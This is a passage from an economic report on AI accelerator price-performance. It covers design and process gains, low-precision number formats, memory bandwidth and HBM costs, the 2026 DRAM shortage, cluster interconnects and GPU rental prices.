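Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the gain from design the "chip specialization return." To estimate the physical part of the gain, they collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. From these they worked out how many transistors a chip has, given its process node and die size, and how many it can use at once, given its clock speed and power limit. In their model, an 800-watt limit reduces the throughput of a large 5-nanometer chip by about 70 percent.

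"The Accelerator Wall" (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) found small design gains in most of the fields it examined. Chips built for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold per unit of area, but better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a design gain of 1.7, or 8 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. From the 65 to the 16 nanometer node, GPUs became 13 to 16 times as fast at rendering video games, with design gains of 1.0 to 1.6. In video decoding, the fastest chip was 64 times as fast as the baseline, but the best chips had design gains below 1, meaning they used their transistors less effectively than the baseline did.

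Neural networks running on FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire after manufacture, were a partial exception. Design gains reached a factor of 6 within a few years, although the fastest designs were faster because they used more of the chip.

These results seem to contradict Dally's mostly because they cover different things. The GPU comparison measures video game performance, which gains little from number formats designed for neural networks, and it ends with the generation before Tensor Cores. The share of gains attributed to physical factors includes the effects of larger dies and higher power as well as the manufacturing process. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected design gains to be largest in new fields and then level off as designers learned what worked. On that view, the decade Dally describes was the early period of AI accelerators and is a poor guide to the next decade.

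Their projections are now mainly of historical interest, because they assumed 5 nanometers would be the last node and TSMC has since introduced 3- and 2-nanometer nodes. For neural networks on FPGAs, they projected further performance gains of only 2.1 to 3.4 times.

### Later estimates of the process gain

In *Defying Moore*, Davies and Sankaralingam estimate how much a newer manufacturing process speeds up AI workloads if the chip design stays the same. They divide a program's running time into work limited by arithmetic speed, work limited by memory bandwidth, and operations too small to keep the chip busy, then estimate how much the newer process speeds up each part.

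From 12 to 3 nanometers, they estimate that 6.7 times as much arithmetic fits on the same area and that the circuits run 2.165 times as fast. Peak arithmetic speed therefore rises 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth stays the same in their model because it doesn't depend on the logic process. For a typical language model, with 64 percent of running time limited by arithmetic, 26 percent by memory and 10 percent by small operations, the overall gain is

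*1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9*

The figure of 2.6 is the square root of 6.7, one of several values they try for how much small operations benefit from extra area. From 7 to 3 nanometers, the gain is only 1.45.

The same process change can thus count as a 14.5-fold or a 2.9-fold gain, depending on whether the forecaster measures peak speed or the time a real program takes. The lower figure depends heavily on the assumption about memory bandwidth. If bandwidth doubled along with the process change, the gain would be 4.7-fold.

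To check the formula, Davies and Sankaralingam predicted how much faster Nvidia's A100 would run six AI programs than the older V100. The predictions were right for one program and too high for the other five. For the language model BERT, they predicted a speedup of 2.3 times and measured 2.1. The results support how they combine the three kinds of work, but don't test their estimates of what a new node contributes, because the A100 also has a different design.

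Their cost figures make the process gain look even smaller. They estimate that a 3-nanometer wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12-nanometer one. A die of the same size that runs language models 2.9 times as fast would then deliver only 1.1 times the performance per dollar of silicon. Peak arithmetic performance per dollar would still be 5.5 times as high.

Davies and Sankaralingam also simulated a specialized 12-nanometer chip and found that it could outperform the 7-nanometer A100 and the 5-nanometer H100. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) puts the advantage over general-purpose 7-nanometer designs at 2.5 times for running models and 2.2 times for training them, and concludes that architecture now matters more than process. These results agree with Dally's view, but a simulated design doesn't have to meet all the demands of a commercial product.

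### Gains that can happen only once

For a forecast, the size of each past gain matters less than whether it can happen again. In a summary of their work for the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe optimization gains as non-recurring, because designers can't use the same idea twice. Better manufacturing processes are the main repeatable source of gains, though they bring less with each node. Davies and Sankaralingam estimate that between 5 and 3 nanometers, power consumption doesn't fall and the cost of a transistor falls by only 4 percent.

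Complex instructions can add little more performance. Dally says that instruction overhead is down to about 11 percent in the GPUs Nvidia ships today, so eliminating it would raise performance by about 12 percent, compared with the factor of 12.5 that complex instructions have contributed since 2012. Larger matrix units can still add performance, but only with more transistors or more power.

Some gains for AI came from making chips worse at other work. Scientific simulations often need FP64, a 64-bit number format that AI doesn't need. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP64 performance on Nvidia's GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, so the B300 is a worse chip for buyers who need FP64. In 2025, AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as the B300 in that format. Nvidia has presumably used the freed transistors for shorter formats. AI companies benefit from this, but the gains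 can't continue once chips have almost no FP64 circuits left to replace.

Sparsity could in principle provide another doubling if one of every four numbers were nonzero instead of two. But not every program can use the present version, so peak figures that include it overstate what many buyers get. Progress has also been slow, because chips work best on regular patterns and zeros in arbitrary places disrupt them. Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that most connections in a neural network can be removed without losing accuracy, and Dally then spent four or five years looking for a way to use this in hardware.

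### How many halvings remain after FP4

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Only two more are possible before each number has a single bit. Dally expects chips to go well below 4 bits, and notes that data compression can store numbers in less than one bit on average. That would save memory, but the chip would still have to decode the numbers before using them. He also acknowledges that the easy gains are gone and the step after FP4 will be harder.

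Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, already needs extra information to stay accurate. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the chip adjusts their range to fit each small group of numbers. It stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the true size to 4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia also limits the range, which makes common values more precise but a few extreme ones inaccurate. According to Dally, this makes 4 bits almost as good as 6.

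The scale factors take up a larger share of the space as the numbers get shorter. With the same grouping, a 2-bit format would need 2.5 bits per number, so memory use would fall by 44 percent instead of 50. A 1-bit format would need 1.5 bits.

Training models in so few bits is still largely at the research stage. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares training methods for medium-sized language models, but leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. Below 4 bits, most of the evidence comes from small models. *TernaryLM* (2026) reports training a 132-million-parameter model with three possible values per weight (about 1.6 bits). The largest such model mentioned in the literature review of *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) has 3.9 billion parameters.

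The same review describes ParetoQ, a comparison of 1- to 4-bit training on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Spending about 90 percent of the training budget in full precision and then switching to few bits worked better than using few bits throughout. If large models need the same approach, even infinitely fast low-bit arithmetic would reduce the cost of training by only about 10 percent. Models with 2 bits or fewer also needed more training data before they stopped improving, which would offset some of the savings.

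Converting a finished model to fewer bits avoids the training problem, but it may work less well as models improve. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) finds that better-trained models lose more when reduced to 1 bit, though they still end up better than weaker models treated the same way.

The best number of bits may even rise as training runs grow. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the precision of each step. The formula's squared prediction error is up to 11 times lower than that of earlier formulas. Unlike them, it implies that the optimal precision increases with the computing budget. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments were far smaller than the largest training runs, but it suggests that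 the companies buying the most accelerators may benefit least from lower-precision formats.

If chips go from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers over the next 12 years and each halving doubles speed, number formats would add 12 percent a year to peak performance. They added 33 percent a year from 2012 to 2024, according to Dally's breakdown. If chips stop at 2 bits, the contribution would fall to 6 percent a year.

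## Adding memory and interconnect

Memory and the links between accelerators have improved more slowly than arithmetic, so forecasts of peak operations per dollar overstate what buyers will gain on many tasks. Memory also makes up most of an accelerator's component cost, and its price depends on demand from the whole electronics industry.

### When memory limits speed

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a task. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models the performance of machine learning systems, credits it to Williams and colleagues (2009). The formula is

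*achievable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)*

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a task does with each byte it loads from memory. If this ratio is lower than the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, the task is memory-bound. The cores then wait for data, so adding cores doesn't help. If the ratio is higher, the task is compute-bound, and faster memory doesn't help.

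Language models do both compute-bound and memory-bound work. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes how a model first processes a user's whole prompt at once. The chip can use each weight it loads for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, so this phase is compute-bound. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to load the weights again for each token, so this phase is memory-bound.

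For example, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs 70 gigabytes to store them. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires 140 billion operations. Reading a 10,000-token prompt takes 1,400 trillion operations, or 20,000 for each byte of weights. Writing one token for one user takes only 2 operations per byte. The table compares the H100 and the GB200 with Rubin, the generation Nvidia now has in production.

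| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | 591 | 625 | 911 |
| Time to read the prompt (compute-bound) | 0.71 s | 0.28 s | 0.08 s |
| Time to write one token (memory-bound) | 20.9 ms | 8.8 ms | 3.6 ms |

The specifications for the H100 and Rubin come from Nvidia, and those for the GB200 come from SemiAnalysis. All speeds exclude sparsity. An H100 could do the arithmetic for one token in 0.07 milliseconds, but it needs 21 milliseconds to load the weights, so its cores are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

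From the H100 to the GB200, prompt processing speeds up by a factor of 2.5 and answer generation by 2.4. At chip prices of $26,000 for the H100 and $37,000 for the GB200, work per dollar rises by factors of 1.8 and 1.7, so peak speed is a fair guide to this step. It is a worse guide to the step from the GB200 to Rubin, which processes the prompt 3.5 times as fast but generates the answer only 2.4 times as fast.

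The GB300 is a more extreme case. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the chip's peak FP4 speed is 15,000 trillion operations per second, 50 percent more than the GB200's, but its memory bandwidth is still 8 terabytes per second. Epoch AI's data imply a price of about $42,000, so a buyer gets 12 percent less bandwidth per dollar than with the GB200. The GB300 does have more usable memory, 278 gigabytes compared with 186, which helps with larger models and longer texts.

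Memory doesn't always fall behind arithmetic. For developers who need 16 bits, bandwidth improved more than arithmetic between the GB200 and Rubin, which is only 1.6 times as fast in FP16. Specifications can also change before a chip ships. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia gave a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second when it launched Rubin in January 2026. A forecast based on that figure would have been 15 percent too high.

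### How software changes the balance

Serving many users at once makes better use of the arithmetic cores, because the chip can use each weight it loads for every user. With 8-bit weights, each additional user adds 2 operations per byte. An H100 therefore needs about 300 simultaneous users to become compute-bound, and a Rubin GPU needs about 460.

This doesn't help with the key-value cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for all the tokens it has already processed. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to reread it for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would reach 69 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, five times the size of the model's weights.

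Model developers have responded by shrinking the cache. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, groups of attention heads (the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another) share cached results, which cuts the cache to 17 gigabytes at the same length. DeepSeek compresses the cache further, to roughly a tenth of its original size. A forecaster who assumes a fixed number of operations per byte will miss these changes, though longer texts and bigger models push memory use back up.

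### Memory per dollar

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate trends in memory from the same Nvidia GPUs as their trends in arithmetic:

| Annual growth, 2007–25 | All data-center GPUs | All, per dollar | Best GPU of each year | Best, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 40.8% | 68.7% | 37% |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 5.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 7.8% | 29.6% | 5.6% |

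At these rates, FP16 performance per dollar doubles every two years, while bandwidth per dollar takes more than nine years to double. Both memory trends per dollar are slower than the improvement in ordinary Intel processors from 2009 to 2019, which was 11.5 percent a year. An accelerator gap based on memory bandwidth would therefore be negative against that baseline.

HBM raised memory per GPU but not memory per dollar. Nvidia introduced it in 2016 with the P100, which had more than twice the bandwidth of any GPU in the previous generation. Since then, capacity and bandwidth have grown about 14 percentage points a year faster on GPUs with HBM than on those with GDDR, the cheaper memory that graphics cards use. But GPUs with HBM cost so much more that the trends per dollar are nearly the same. Capacity per dollar grew 11.4 percent a year for GPUs with GDDR, slightly faster than for all GPUs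 together.

These figures divide memory by the price of the whole GPU, so they don't measure the price of memory itself. A buyer also gets more arithmetic for the same money, and most buyers need both. Suppose a company's programs spend half their time on compute-bound work and half on memory-bound work. If FP16 performance and bandwidth per dollar keep growing at 40.8 and 7.8 percent a year, they will be 30.6 and 2.12 times as high after ten years. The company then gets

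*1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 30.6 + 0.5 ÷ 2.12) = 4.0*

times as much work per dollar, or 15 percent more each year. Growth slows from 22 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth, because memory takes up more and more of the running time. The FP16 trend alone would predict a 31-fold gain.

That is probably too pessimistic over ten years, since chip designers can respond as well. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) argues that raising peak speed and bandwidth together is fundamentally difficult, but that designers could give up some peak speed for a better balance. Accelerator designers have instead favored peak speed, often dropping caches to make room for more arithmetic units. If buyers cared more about memory-bound work, bandwidth could improve somewhat faster while peak speed improved more slowly.

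Other limits are harder to design around. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older manufacturing process, where fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an on-chip operation takes a few. Bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. That delay matters most for services that must produce each token in under a millisecond.

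### What the components cost

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the components of their accelerators. The brackets give two uncertainty ranges for each share:

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56, 42–62) | 63% (60–67, 54–73) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17, 10–20) | 13% (10–16, 9–19) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24, 12–27) | 15% (11–19, 9–22) |
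| Other parts | 15% (13–18, 11–21) | 10% (8–10, 7–12) |

The first range varies only the component's own cost, between its 5th and 95th percentiles. The second, wider range also moves every other cost to the opposite extreme. For memory, the narrower ranges for the two quarters don't overlap, but the wider ones do. Memory's share very likely rose, since the wider ranges apply only if all four cost estimates are far off at once. The evidence that packaging's share fell is weaker, because even its narrower ranges overlap.

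Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes HBM's larger share to accelerators containing more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, for example, while the H200 has 141. The larger share therefore doesn't mean that HBM became more expensive per gigabyte. The four companies' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

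Logic dies account for only about 13 percent of an accelerator's component cost, so making the same dies 20 percent cheaper would reduce that cost by just 2.6 percent. This matters for forecasts based on Moore's law, because new manufacturing processes affect price-performance mainly by letting designers fit more computing onto each die, and much less by lowering the cost of an accelerator.

### Where supply has been tight

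TSMC packages most leading accelerators using a technology called CoWoS, which places logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production.

That difference affects how quickly shortages ease. Accelerator designers could get more logic wafers by outbidding makers of phone and computer chips. They were already buying nearly all the packaging and HBM, so for more they had to wait for new factories.

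Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. HBM then became scarce. Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027 and reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make it. Logic may become the next bottleneck because Rubin's move to a 3-nanometer process will raise AI's share of demand for the most advanced wafers.

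### How HBM prices affect accelerator prices

Memory makes up a much smaller share of accelerator purchase prices than of component costs, because Nvidia in particular sells its accelerators for several times their production cost. Epoch AI puts the HBM supply available for 2025 production at about $32 billion. Accelerator purchases in its price-performance data total about $196 billion for 2025, so HBM made up about 16 percent of purchase prices.

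If HBM prices double and sellers pass on the extra cost dollar for dollar, then

*rise in accelerator prices = 0.16 × 100 percent = 16 percent*

Performance per dollar falls by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.16, or 14 percent. At the FP16 trend of 41 percent a year, technical progress makes up for this in about five months. A second doubling would raise prices more, by 28 percent, because HBM would by then make up 32 ÷ 116 = 28 percent of the price.

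The 16 percent is approximate because the two datasets cover different chips. The HBM figure covers the whole world market, including memory in chips that had not yet reached customers. The purchases include chips from Huawei and Cambricon but leave out those from several smaller designers. If the calculation included only the four large designers' HBM, the share would still be about 15 percent.

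It is also an average over buyers with very different costs. Google and Amazon get their own chips for much less than Nvidia's customers pay, so memory makes up more of the price and a memory shortage affects them more. Sellers also may not pass on higher memory costs dollar for dollar. If HBM prices doubled, a seller that kept its percentage markup constant would raise prices by around 60 percent, because HBM is about that share of its component costs.

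### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is stacked DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones, and DRAM became far more expensive in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter, and analysts projected a further rise of 58 to 63 percent in the second. Together, the two increases would triple the price in six months.

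The surge continued into the autumn. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint research figures cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Average revenue per unit therefore rose by a factor of about 4.5, though part of the increase may come from a shift toward more expensive kinds of memory.

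In August, companies that assemble servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle warned customers that systems with Nvidia chips would in many cases cost over 15 percent more from early 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, attributes the increase to memory and notes that Amazon had already raised its GPU prices by 20 percent.

In November, the Financial Times reported that Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro were asking customers to pay more for orders they had already signed. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* reports that prices rose by at least 20 to 30 percent for GPU servers and at least tripled for servers with general-purpose processors and a lot of memory. The price of some orders rose by 45 percent between signing and delivery.

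Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but one dispute is public. The trading firm XTX Markets is suing Dell in Ireland over a $549 million server order. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* reports that, according to XTX, Dell asked for another $62 million to $70 million, or 11 to 13 percent, because of component costs. Dell contests the claims.

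HBM can explain only a small part of the increases. Samsung and SK Hynix raised their 2026 prices for HBM3E, the type in Blackwell chips, by almost 20 percent. At a 16 percent share, that adds about 3 percent to the price of an accelerator. The rest presumably comes mostly from ordinary memory elsewhere in the server, which accelerator prices don't include. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and its general-purpose processors can have up to 54 terabytes of other DRAM.

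A simple calculation supports this explanation. In August, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for server DRAM would rise about 270 percent in 2026. If sellers passed on the increase dollar for dollar, the price of a server would rise 20 to 30 percent if ordinary memory had been 7 to 11 percent of it, and would triple if memory had been 74 percent. Both shares are plausible for the two types of server.

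For buyers of complete GPU servers, a price rise of 20 to 30 percent cancels six to nine months of progress at the FP16 trend rate. A price-performance series that covers only accelerators, such as Epoch AI's, would leave out most of this loss.

### Memory as a link to other chips

HBM prices may still catch up with those of ordinary memory, because both kinds come from the same factories. Sharma (2026) reports in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* that the memory maker Micron has to give up about three bits of conventional memory for each bit of HBM it makes. Micron therefore has reason to make HBM only if a gigabyte of it earns at least as much as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, plus a little more to cover stacking. When DRAM triples in price, so does this minimum. Long-term contracts can only delay this effect.

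Memory links accelerators more closely to general chip progress, even though their chip design makes them less dependent on it. Memory is an accelerator's most expensive component, and phones, laptops and ordinary servers use it too. As memory's share of the cost grows, the forecast depends more on the DRAM market.

The DRAM market is hard to predict. In January 2026, TrendForce expected average DRAM prices to rise 50 to 55 percent in the first quarter, but conventional contract prices rose 90 to 95 percent. For 2027, the Korean brokerage KB Securities expects DRAM demand to grow 25 percent and supply 18 percent. The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group has said the shortage could last until 2030.

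A memory shortage can widen or shrink the accelerator gap, depending on the baseline, without any difference in accelerator technology. Suppose memory prices double, and memory is 16 percent of the price of accelerators and 30 percent of a chip index (an invented weight). Accelerator prices rise by 15 log points and the index by 26, so the gap widens by 11 points that year. If the baseline contains no memory, as with the cost per transistor of Intel's processors, the gap shrinks by 15 points instead.

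### From a chip to a cluster

Companies train and run large models on clusters of many accelerators, so they care about the price-performance of the whole cluster:

*cluster price-performance = (number of chips × peak speed × utilization) ÷ (cost of chips + host computers + network)*

Utilization is the average speed programs achieve as a share of peak speed. It falls when cores wait for memory or for data from other chips, and when software uses the hardware poorly.

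*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates from the analyst Stacy Rasgon that GPUs make up 39 percent of the capital cost of an AI data center, networking about 13 percent, and general-purpose processors about 3 percent. Buyers thus spend about a third as much on networking as on GPUs.

SemiAnalysis gives costs for two complete systems. One of them, a rack with 72 GB200 GPUs, costs a large cloud company $3.1 million, and networking, storage and other items bring the total to about $3.9 million. These extras are 21 percent of the total, so the network's share is at most 21 percent. Epoch AI's data center model counts all such extras as networking, so it probably overstates the network's cost somewhat.

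An eight-GPU H100 server costs $250,000 with the same extras, or about $31,000 per GPU. The GB200 costs $54,000 per GPU, 1.7 times as much. It has 2.5 times the peak speed, so it delivers about 1.5 times as much peak performance per dollar. Based on chip prices alone, the figure was 1.8.

Utilization can change this result more than the extra costs do. If an H100 cluster runs at 40 percent of its peak and a GB200 cluster at 50 percent, the GB200's advantage per dollar rises from 1.5 to 1.8. If the GB200 cluster runs at only 30 percent, the advantage falls to 1.1.

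Suppose GPUs are 39 percent of a data center's cost and their price-performance doubles, while everything else costs the same per unit of computing. The total cost per unit then falls by only 19.5 percent, which raises the data center's price-performance by 24 percent. In practice, faster chips also reduce the number of servers, cables and buildings a company needs, so the other costs usually fall too.

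### Links between accelerators

Nvidia's first NVLink, from 2014, had a bandwidth of 160 gigabytes per second, according to Nvidia's developer blog. The link has become much faster since then, but the chips it connects have improved more quickly in the latest generations:

| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU, terabytes per second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |
| GPUs that NVLink connects in one system | 8 | 72 | 72 |
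| Combined NVLink bandwidth, terabytes per second | 7.2 | 130 | 216 |
| Peak FP8 operations per byte of NVLink bandwidth | 2,200 | 2,800 | 5,800 |

The last row applies the roofline idea to communication. A program on Rubin must do twice as much arithmetic per byte exchanged as one on the GB200, or the cores will sit idle until data arrives over the link. As with memory, Nvidia's early figures for Rubin were higher. Its first description of the system gave 14.4 terabytes per second for a tray of four GPUs, or 3.6 per GPU.

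The number of GPUs in one NVLink system matters because communication between systems is much slower. Each GB200 can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink but only 50 over the network that connects it to other racks. Moving from 8 to 72 GPUs per system keeps far more traffic on NVLink.

This especially helps mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized subnetworks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. All the experts have to stay in memory, so developers spread them over many GPUs, and tokens constantly move between those GPUs.

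### Measured gains from rack-scale systems

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running a large mixture-of-experts model on the GB200 rack and on H100 servers at three per-user speeds, starting with the lowest.

| GB200, per million tokens | H100, per million tokens | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| $0.082 | $0.59 | 7 times |
| $0.091 | $1.45 | 16 times |
| $0.11 | $2.18 | 20 times |

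These advantages are much larger than the difference in peak speed. A GB200 costs 1.6 times as much per hour as an H100, so these gains per dollar mean that each GB200 produces 11 to 32 times as many tokens. Its peak speed is only 2.5 times as high in FP8, or 5 times if it uses FP4, which the H100 doesn't support. The rest must come from faster links, more memory and better software.

The comparison may exaggerate the advantage. Some setups process the prompt and generate the answer on separate groups of chips, and SemiAnalysis warns that it calculates their cost per token from only one group, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from ordinary setups. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* also finds that eight-GPU systems hit a communication limit on large models, and puts the rack's cost per token as low as a fifteenth of the AMD MI355X's. But it relies on the same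 kind of public benchmarks, and its lowest figure applies only to services that respond very quickly.

Comparing the rack with a server from the same generation better isolates the rack's effect. The rack's advantage can disappear when it is compared with an eight-GPU server that uses the B200, a Blackwell GPU. For the newer model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* shows that the GB200 rack costs 175 percent more than the B200, while the GB300 rack costs about the same as the B200. On a test that imitates AI agents working through long tasks, the GB300 rack costs 54 percent more than the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. The systems run different software, which may account for part of the difference and could change quickly.

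Nvidia projects that Rubin will cut the cost per token to a tenth of the GB200's, based on one model and one combination of prompt and answer lengths. For training mixture-of-experts models, it projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs, and this fourfold reduction is close to the 3.5-fold increase in peak speed. Forecasters can reasonably extend the peak trend to training, but not the tenfold figure to all uses of language models.

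Gains from better communication are also limited. A cluster that runs at 40 percent of its peak can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from higher utilization. Connecting more GPUs with NVLink could bring some programs closer to that limit, but Blackwell already raised the number connected from 8 to 72, and Rubin's standard rack stays at 72.

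## Separating technical progress from margins and shortages

An accelerator can become better or worse value without changing at all, because sellers adjust their margins and buyers compete for a limited supply. In 2026, prices rose even for accelerators that had been on sale for years. To tell such changes apart from technical progress, it helps to write the price as marginal cost times the markup:

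*price-performance = performance ÷ (marginal cost × markup)*

If a new chip is twice as fast, costs 25 percent more to make and sells at the same markup (price divided by production cost), its price-performance rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. If the markup also rises by 60 percent, the price doubles and price-performance doesn't improve, even though the technical progress is the same. A falling markup makes technical progress look faster than it is.

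Marginal cost isn't a pure measure of technology either. When memory is scarce, for example, the same chip costs more to make.

### Rising prices in 2026

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU that companies also use for AI, cost about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia's US marketplace listed it at $13,250 earlier in 2026 and now lists it at $16,000. The card's speed hasn't changed, so its performance per dollar has fallen by 46 percent.

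Rents rose as well. Companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, often called neoclouds, mostly use contracts of six months or longer. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month, puts the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026 in *The Great GPU Shortage*.

Older and newer chips both became more expensive to rent in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) compared rents in January and October, using data from the index provider Ornn. According to Asianet Newsable, rents rose 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200, about 65 percent for the RTX PRO 6000 and 35 percent for the H100, and the six-year-old A100 also became more expensive. A report on the Russian site ixbt.com, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives different figures from the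 same source: 143 percent for the H200, 111 percent for the B200, 73 percent for the RTX PRO 6000, 54 percent for the H100 and 9 percent for the A100.

Every rent rose in both reports, and the chips rank in the same order. Ornn builds its index from completed trades instead of list prices, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*, though a16z has a stake in the company.

Sources disagree much more about the level of rents, partly because they measure different kinds of price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines spot and contract prices. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives on-demand list prices from the neocloud Nebius. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" rents without specifying the type of rental.

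| Price per GPU-hour | Type | Date | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis survey | One-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 → $2.35 | – |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Spot and contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | $2.84 → $2.80 | – |
| Nebius | On-demand list price | Before and after October 1, 2026 | $3.85 → $4.50 | $7.15 → $8.50 |
| EconoTimes | Not specified | November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | $9.52 |

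The B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's FP8 speed. At Nebius' new prices, the B200 costs 1.9 times as much per hour, so a dollar buys about 32 percent more computing than on the H100. At EconoTimes' prices, it costs 3.2 times as much, so a dollar buys about 23 percent less. A forecaster who relies on rental prices could therefore conclude that the B200 made computing either cheaper or more expensive, depending on the source.

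The composite index barely moved while contract prices rose by 38 percent. Prices for short rentals can be slow to reflect a shortage because providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, the chips sell out. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

Posted prices for older chips have sometimes fallen. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks on-demand listings from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians also reflect changes in which GPUs were on offer, since some in the newest group, such as the B300, weren't yet on sale in 2024.

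Even within a single series, the measured rate of decline depends on the dates chosen. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' price range for a one-year H100 contract was $3.05 in the first half of 2023, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.40 in April 2026. Rents therefore fell by about 21 percent a year to October 2025, but only 8 percent a year to April 2026.

Chips kept improving while rents rose. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips running leading AI models produced up to 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips had a year earlier. That figure includes software improvements, so it overstates the progress in hardware, but it is hard to reconcile with stagnating chips.

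### How a shortage raises rents

The user-cost formula, which earlier gave the rental weights for different kinds of capital, also relates the rent of a chip to its purchase price:

*yearly rent = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − expected rate of price change)*

The interest rate covers the money tied up in the chip, and depreciation covers wear and failures. The last term is the change owners expect in the chip's market price. Owners of accelerators usually expect a fall, which adds to the rent. Electricity, buildings and staff are additional costs.

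Suppose an H100 costs $30,000 including its share of the server. This is close to the median asking price of $30,750 for refurbished systems in Hashrate Index's *Announcement*. Assume that interest and depreciation are 10 percent each, and that owners expect the price to fall by 20 percent over the next year. The rent is then

*$30,000 × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) = $12,000 a year*

or $1.37 an hour if the chip is always in use. Now a shortage raises the price to $40,000, but owners expect it to end within a year and the price to fall to $24,000, exactly where it would have been without the shortage. That is an expected fall of 40 percent, so the rent becomes

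*$40,000 × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40) = $24,000 a year*

The chip is the same, but its purchase price rises by a third and its rent doubles. Rents therefore exaggerate short-lived shortages, which makes them a poor measure of the long-run trend.

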